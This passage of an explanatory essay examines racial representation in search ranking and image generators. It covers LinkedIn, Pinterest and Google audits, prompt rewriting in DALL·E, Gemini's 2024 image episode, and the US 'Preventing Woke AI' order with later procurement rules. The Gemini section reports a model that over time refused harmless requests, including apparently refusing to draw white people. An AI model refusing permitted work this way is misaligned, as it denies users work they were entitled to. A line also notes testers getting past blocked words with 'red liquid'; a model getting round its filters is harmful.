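A single fixed order can seldom satisfy this constraint exactly. Their method therefore calculates how often each item should appear in each position, choosing the most useful combination that meets the constraint, and shows different orders to different users. This is fair on average, though any one user may still see a page that favors one group. If one group's items really are far less relevant, the constraint gives no reason to move them up, whereas equal exposure would.

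The last method has no target share. It gives a page credit for relevance and takes some away when the items are too alike. Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Online Matters*, describe how Pinterest, a site where people save and share pictures, does this with a determinantal point process, which scores a set of pictures as

score = 2θ × (sum of the relevance scores) + ln det(S)

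where S is a table of how similar each picture is to each other one, and det(S), its determinant, shrinks towards zero as the pictures become more alike. For two pictures with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². An unrelated pair loses nothing, while a pair with a similarity of 0.9 loses 1.66. If θ is 5, a picture that closely resembles the first one must be about 0.17 more relevant than an unrelated picture to be chosen with it. A higher θ favours relevance and a lower one favours variety. Nobody has to choose a benchmark, but somebody still has to choose θ and decide what counts as similar.

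### LinkedIn's search for recruiters

LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 in the tool that recruiters use to find candidates. It applied the rule only to gender, and the target for each search was the mix of men and women among all the candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. Half of several hundred thousand recruiters saw the reordered results. Geyik and colleagues measured skew as

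skew = ln(group's share of the first k results / its target share)

In LinkedIn's test, the worse-off gender in each search went from an average of about 77% of its target share of the first 100 results to 99% (a change in skew from −0.259 to −0.011). The proportion of searches that met the minimums at every position rose from 33% to 95%. The test did not measure who got hired, but the numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, so LinkedIn extended the system to all recruiters.

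MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that Monster, a rival job site, did not correct for bias in the same way.

In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023), LinkedIn later explained where reordering fits in its policy. The company expects its models to give equally qualified people similar scores regardless of group. It treats representative results as a separate product decision and rules out affirmative action inside the models, partly because a correction there could go wrong if nobody maintained it. The company had also introduced "diversity nudges", which alert recruiters when a search has turned up few women and suggest broader criteria.

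*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025), the first independent audit of the recruiter search, suggests that the 2018 results no longer hold, at least in the version the auditors could use. The researchers collected results for 78 searches, covering about 26,000 candidates, between December 2024 and May 2025, and never saw a diversity nudge. Average skew for the worse-off gender was −0.360 in the first 25 results and −0.213 in the first 100, or about 70% and 81% of the target share. Women were usually the worse-off group near the top. They were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 when the researchers repeated a search on later days.

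Some of this skew would arise by chance, because a short list rarely matches a target exactly. In random orderings, women's average skew in the first 25 results was −0.105, compared with −0.144 in the detailed searches and −0.253 in the searches for job titles. But a working minimum-share rule should do better than a random order. The auditors used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that hides candidates outside the user's extended network, so LinkedIn may have balanced a list that the auditors could see only in part. The company may also have changed the rule since 2019.

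Behzad and colleagues think LinkedIn probably still corrects its ranking to some extent, because the imbalance fades further down the list. This is weak evidence, since any list's mix must approach that of the whole pool by the end.

They found no consistent pattern by race, but their test could easily have missed one. They inferred race from names, using software that agreed with human annotators only 72% of the time on whether a person was white.

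### Skin tone on Pinterest

Pinterest's software assigns each picture of a person to a range of skin tones, and the site varies the ranges in results for subjects such as fashion and beauty. Pinterest first used a simple round-robin, which takes the best remaining picture from each range in turn, and later switched to a determinantal point process. Silva and colleagues measured diversity as the share of searches or recommendation requests for which every range appeared among the top results, usually the first ten that showed skin. The table lists some of their experiments.

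| Part of the site and date | Change | Effect on diversity | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, October 2020 | Round-robin | +250% | Engagement rose |
| Search, April 2021 | Determinantal point process instead | Minor | Engagement rose |
| Related products, September–November 2020 | Round-robin | +270% | Neutral |
| Related products, March–April 2022 | Determinantal point process instead | Small fall | Clicks and saves rose by over 5%, share of users buying by 1.3% |
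| New users' home feed, September 2021 | Round-robin | +650% | Neutral |

These increases are relative, and Silva and colleagues don't give the starting levels. A rise of 250% could be from 2% of searches to 7%, or from 20% to 70%. The measure also counts only whether each range appears, so a page with seven people from the lightest of four ranges and one from each of the others could count as fully diverse.

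Still, the results support the claim that relevance often doesn't justify the original order. If light-skinned models had been at the top because users found those pictures much more useful, reordering should have reduced engagement. Pinterest extended the system to several other countries, where diversity in search rose by 200% to 400%, and was still developing it in March 2023.

### The repaired "CEO" search

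When Feng and Shah tested Google's image results for "CEO", the earlier shortage of women had disappeared. The University of Washington reported that their team wondered whether the bias "had only been fixed on the surface". A search for "CEO United States" showed almost all men near the top, and "CEO UK" returned only men. Bing's results had the same problem.

They then searched for ten occupations on Google, the Chinese engine Baidu, the South Korean engine Naver and the Russian engine Yandex, with and without "United States" added to the search, and collected up to 200 pictures per search. Adding those words changed the share of women on all four engines, especially in the first 50 results. On Google, "CEO" and "chief executive officer" also gave different shares of women.

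Feng and Shah conclude that search engines had fixed individual queries rather than the system. That is plausible, but they could observe only the results, and adding "United States" to a query may also bring up different pages, such as articles about the heads of the largest companies. Either way, users who typed a longer query still got skewed results. The study concerned gender, but correcting a list of queries about race would also leave longer versions of them uncorrected.

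A general rule worked better in their tests. It filled each position with the next picture from whichever gender was furthest below its share of the workforce. For "CEO United States" on Google, the average divergence from workforce figures fell from 0.172 to 0.021, where 0 is a perfect match. The divergence fell for all ten occupations, though only from 0.135 to 0.100 for primary school teachers.

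### Objections and replies

Ranking can't show pictures that aren't in the index, and Silva and colleagues accept that a site with few pictures of dark-skinned people needs to find more. But many of the pictures missing from results are in the index. They drop out before the final ranking, when the system narrows billions of items to a few hundred candidates. Pinterest now keeps the best matches from each skin tone range in separate groups so that they reach the final ranking. In related products, this increased diversity by 8% among the candidates but by only about 1% in the final results.

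Reordering results by group requires labels. Getting them without invading people's privacy is an unsolved problem, according to *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021). Pinterest labels pictures and does not try to infer users' ethnicity. This works for photos of nail polish, but recruiters search for people, so reordering their results requires labels for individuals. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race. LinkedIn can estimate race for the rest to measure disparities across large groups, but Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues object to changing individuals' scores using labels they know are partly wrong. Shuffling results at random needs no labels, but it has little effect. In Feng and Shah's tests, it left the divergence for "CEO United States" between 0.144 and 0.175.

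A group rule may also produce results the user didn't ask for. Someone who searches for "braids for Black women" doesn't want every skin tone, and a recruiter doesn't want unqualified candidates. Companies can limit this problem by reordering only items above a minimum relevance, as Pinterest did with round-robin, or by basing the target on the candidates who meet the criteria, as LinkedIn did. Pinterest also leaves existing users' home feeds alone, because people may expect those to follow their tastes. But a system that decides which queries need variety can misjudge an unusual wording, the same problem that arose with "CEO". Silva and colleagues suggest that users could eventually control the level of diversity.

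A harder objection is that spreading attention evenly doesn't make the content less demeaning. Fair-ranking rules count people without accounting for how a picture shows them, so a minimum share of Black faces would apply to searches for "thief" just as it would to searches for "lawyer". Supporters can reply that ranking can also push degrading pages down, as seems to have happened with searches for "black girls". But that requires judging the content, which none of these formulas does.

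An image generator that produces one picture of a lawyer has no list to reorder. If it produces several candidates and shows the best, a developer could apply a similar rule to that choice, but only if the candidates vary enough. Developers have more scope to change the ranking when a model answers from search results, because they can reorder the retrieved pages before passing them to the model.

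## The case for fixing the outputs

A developer can also leave the data and the ranking alone and change what finally reaches the user. Supporters of this approach rely on three claims:

1. Representational harm occurs when a system shows something.
2. What a system ought to show depends on the request.
3. Developers can change outputs without training a new model from scratch.

Corvi and colleagues hold that a system does representational harm as soon as it produces the output, which fits the claim about when harm occurs. An association that never affected any output would then harm nobody. But developers can only correct the outputs they think to check, and language models that answer direct questions about race well still show stereotypes in indirect tests. Checking outputs one at a time would also miss the stereotype in the hypothetical generator that shows all Black people as athletes,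 because each picture would pass on its own.

The claim that the right output depends on the request is the strongest of the three. Developers choose training data before users make requests, so the same data must serve a user who wants "a lawyer" and one who wants the signers of the Declaration of Independence. A search engine can respond to the query but can only reorder existing pictures. A correction made between the request and the generation of the picture can treat the two requests differently if it can tell them apart.

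Developers can change outputs quickly, as Google did with some AI Overview warnings in August 2026. Whether the changes work as intended depends on the method.

### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt rewriting changes a user's request before it reaches the image generator. If the request involves people but doesn't specify their race, software adds a racial description. Suppose a company wants four groups, including white people, to appear equally often, but its model draws only white lawyers by default. The software adds the name of one group, chosen at random, to each request for a lawyer. If the model follows the added word 80% of the time and otherwise draws a white lawyer, 40% of the lawyers will be white (25% + 20% of the other 75%) and each of the other groups will make up 20%.

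In July 2022, OpenAI made an early change of this general kind to its image generator, DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique the company applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

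That figure is hard to interpret without the starting level, which can't have been much above 8%. A rise from 1% to 12% would fit, and so would one from 8% to 96%. OpenAI said it aimed to reflect the world's population more accurately, but the evaluation measured only whether the pictures looked diverse to users.

OpenAI published more about its next model, DALL·E 3. In ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 expanded vague requests into detailed prompts for DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in early test pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore changed GPT-4's instructions so that it would describe more varied people when a request didn't specify their appearance.

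OpenAI scored several versions on how well they made the intended changes. The original instructions scored 60.8, the new instructions 64.0, and the new instructions followed by a second rewriting model 77.1. These scores are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0, citing trade-offs with speed, performance and user experience.

OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting a prompt may also alter its meaning, carry biases of its own or go against the user's preferences. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. The description of one person can also affect how DALL·E 3 depicts another. When a prompt put an Asian guitarist beside a violinist of unspecified race, the model tended to make the violinist Asian as well, but an African guitarist had no such effect.

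### Fine-tuning, steering and refusing

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model. To move the model's pictures toward a target mix of groups, a developer can generate a batch, have a classifier label the people in it, compare each group's share with the target, and adjust the model to shrink the difference. AlDahoul and colleagues instead trained 12 versions of one model, each for a different combination of race and gender. Another method, which takes less computing, trains only "soft tokens", lists of numbers that act like extra words in the prompt. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) include it in their review of earlier work in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* and warn that badly chosen controls can lower picture quality, make the pictures too alike or overshoot the target.

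Steering leaves the model unchanged and intervenes while it removes noise from a picture. One way is to add a term to the guidance formula given earlier:

prediction used = usual prediction + v × (prediction for "a Black person" − prediction without a prompt)

where v sets the strength of the push. Applying this to a chosen share of requests moves the results towards a target ratio. Raza and colleagues describe a method called Fair Diffusion that gives developers this kind of control without retraining. OpenAI used steering in DALL·E 3 for sexual content. When a classifier flagged a finished picture as racy, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to push the new picture away from whatever had triggered it. On a set of difficult prompts, the rate of unintended racy pictures fell to 0.7%. OpenAI did not use the method for race.

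A service can also refuse a request or block a finished picture. This suits slurs and demeaning images, which have no acceptable version. It can't correct a model's tendency to show lawyers as white, because no single picture of a white lawyer is objectionable. Lists of blocked words are also easy to get around. People testing DALL·E 3 could ask for "red liquid" instead of blood.

These methods do more to change who appears than how they are portrayed. In the *BiasIG* tests, prompt rewriting improved the overall mix of people more than it weakened stereotypes. *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with a prompt for people celebrating a festival in India. All four relied on a narrow set of familiar depictions, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one its developers had adjusted using human feedback. The test included only 15 Gemini pictures for this prompt,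 so the result is suggestive at best.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that within three weeks users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

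The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But he said a user who specifies "a white veterinarian with a dog", or people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

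Raghavan said Google's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which led to the images of the Vikings and the soldiers. He said the model also became far more cautious over time than Google had intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. He denied that Google had meant it to refuse to create pictures of any group.

Raghavan's explanation of the Vikings is convincing. "A Viking" doesn't mention race, so a system that checks only for racial terms will treat it like "a firefighter". Taken literally, OpenAI's description of when its 2022 technique applied would also have covered Vikings. His explanation of the refusals is less convincing. General caution doesn't explain why users noticed refusals about white people in particular, and Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning had changed the model, the prompts or both.

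Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable". In a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024), he promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Google said it would test the feature extensively before letting it generate pictures of people again.

By early 2026 Gemini was drawing people again, using a newer model. A classifier labelled nearly all the people drawn in Balestrio's test as white, so at least the version tested did not show the range of people that Raghavan thought users might want.

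### The cost in historical accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how requests for diversity affect pictures of real events. Its 756 test items each name an event and a role in it, and 600 of them test race. GPT-4o proposed the events, then used passages from Wikipedia to label the racial groups involved. Two people checked 100 of the race items and found about 92.5% of the labels correct.

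The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to show representative people in each role, with and without a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". A classifier sorted the faces into seven groups, and each picture received a score:

accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7

If everyone in a role was white and the picture shows white, Black and Latino people, the picture correctly includes or omits five of the seven groups and scores 71%.

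DALL·E 3's average accuracy for race fell from 64.9% to about 56.5% with the diversity phrases. Stable Diffusion's fell by about 3 points with one phrase and 5 with the other. The paper's best-known number, a 181.66% increase in the gap between the diversity shown and the real diversity, mostly reflects gender, because it averages a rise of about 57% for race and 307% for gender.

The diversity phrases made the pictures less accurate, but most of the error occurred without them. DALL·E 3 got about 2.5 of the seven groups wrong per picture without the phrases and 3.0 with them. The face classifier may have caused some of the errors, and so may OpenAI's own prompt rewriting, if it was active during the tests. Removing diversity instructions would therefore make such pictures more accurate, but they would still be unreliable.

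### Overcorrection

Even when a request has no historically correct answer, an instruction to be diverse can replace one skew with another. Raza and colleagues had five image generators draw a CEO, a nurse, a software engineer, a teacher and an athlete. Each model drew every occupation ten times from a plain prompt and ten times with an explicit diversity instruction, and people then labelled the pictures. The table shows the percentages of Asian, Black and white people in some of the results.

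| Model and occupation | Plain prompt (Asian / Black / white) | With diversity instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4, CEO | 0 / 0 / 100 | 89 / 11 / 0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, nurse | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, teacher | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Grok-2 Image, nurse | 30 / 0 / 70 | 30 / 70 / 0 |
| DALL·E 3, CEO | 80 / 10 / 10 | 40 / 20 / 40 |
| FLUX.1-dev, nurse | 10 / 0 / 90 | 17 / 0 / 83 |

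Across all 25 combinations of model and occupation, the instruction cut the number of all-white sets from six to none, but it raised the number of sets with no white people from five to 11. The study is small and includes no significance tests, but chance is unlikely to explain so many sets without white people. A model that was equally likely to show each of the three groups would produce such a set less than 2% of the time.

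One likely reason is that a model generates each picture separately. A single person can't be diverse, so the model may treat the word as meaning someone who isn't white in all ten pictures. A service can avoid this by choosing a group at random for each request, as in the lawyer example, so that each group's share depends on the random choice rather than on how the model interprets "diverse". The service would still have to decide what the shares should be.

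### Whether context solves the problem

Google's explanation suggests that a system should show a range of people only when the request allows one. Wan and colleagues tested a version of this idea by having a language model look up who took part in an event and add those facts to the prompt for DALL·E 3. With facts from Wikipedia, accuracy for race rose to about 69%, higher than with no diversity instruction. Facts that the language model recalled from memory were less reliable, and accuracy was 66.1% with one diversity phrase and 60.9% with the other. When the researchers only told the language model to think step by step, it could correctly state who was there and then plan ways to change who was shown.

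This is a good answer to the complaint about Vikings, though the test favored the method. The researchers retrieved facts for the system the same way they had when preparing the correct answers, so both relied on much the same documents. Even so, the system got about two of the seven groups wrong per picture. Every test item had a historical answer, so the study doesn't show whether the method would preserve variety where history doesn't restrict it.

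Google and its critics agree about how to depict Vikings. Most of the political argument is about requests like "a lawyer". What to show for these depends on the choice of benchmark, so looking up facts can't settle it.

### Falsification, defaults and disclosure

After the Gemini episode, some critics accused Google of having a culture with a "pro-diversity bias", while other people saw a well-meant attempt that had gone wrong, as Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reported. The US government has since sided with the critics. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025 and the Federal Register published, argues that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) replaces a commitment to truth with preferred outcomes. Its examples include a model that changed the race or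 sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of other races.

On this view, imposing diversity on images falsifies them. People increasingly learn from AI systems, including about the past, so a developer who secretly changes a picture of the Founding Fathers to serve a social goal misleads them, however good the goal. The argument is hard to reject for historical pictures, and refusing to depict some racial groups but not others is wrong on almost any account of fairness.

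The objection to adjusting outputs is weaker when a request has no factual answer, because a model's default isn't the truth either. In Mucher and colleagues' tests, Imagen 4 Fast drew far fewer Black people than census figures would suggest. A developer who raised that number would bring the pictures closer to the census, yet the order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI. Its defenders could reply that it targets changes that reduce accuracy and allows those that improve it, but the wording leaves this open.

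Others argue that leaving a default alone is also a choice. A company that knows its model draws white people almost every time, and releases it anyway, has decided that users should see those pictures. OpenAI writes that it "consciously" chose to show more varied groups, and concedes that the result may not match the population of any particular place. Developers already filter the data, set the guidance scale and train models on people's preferences, so no commercial model has an untouched default. This weakens the objection that tolerating a skew differs from creating one, and that a company which sets racial targets takes on a power it doesn't have to.

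A third group would let companies alter outputs as long as they tell the user. A service could show the rewritten prompt beside the picture and let the user edit it. If Google was rewriting Gemini users' prompts, this would have made the changes visible immediately. It would also accommodate both users who want a racially varied set of pictures and those who don't. Disclosure does less for people who later see the picture without the prompt, such as in an advertisement or a school presentation. Fine-tuning is also harder to disclose because it adds no text to the prompt, though a company could publish its target shares for each group and its test results.

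### The US order and what followed

The order applies only to federal purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this last condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), so the order accepts part of the case for disclosure.

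The order defines a large language model as one that produces language, although two of its three examples concern images. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) partly closed this gap by telling agencies on 11 December to use the memo's guidance "where practicable" when buying image, voice or multimodal generators. The memo also restates the neutrality principle without the order's words "such as DEI".

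Under the memo, every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. It will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

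Agencies have since carried out the order in different ways. In May 2026, the Energy Department issued instructions to its contracting staff in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of it, and the complaints covered its "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

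The final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, mostly drops that term and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias. The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend their use at any time. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

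The Pentagon kept closer to the original language. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), a memo of 20 October gives Pentagon buyers template wording to enforce both principles. The memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory, though each part of the department can adapt the wording to the purchase.

None of these texts sets a benchmark for how often a racial group should appear. The neutrality principle covers judgments that developers intentionally build in, so it could apply to a hidden instruction to diversify pictures of lawyers, but would not clearly apply to a model that draws almost only white lawyers because of its training data.
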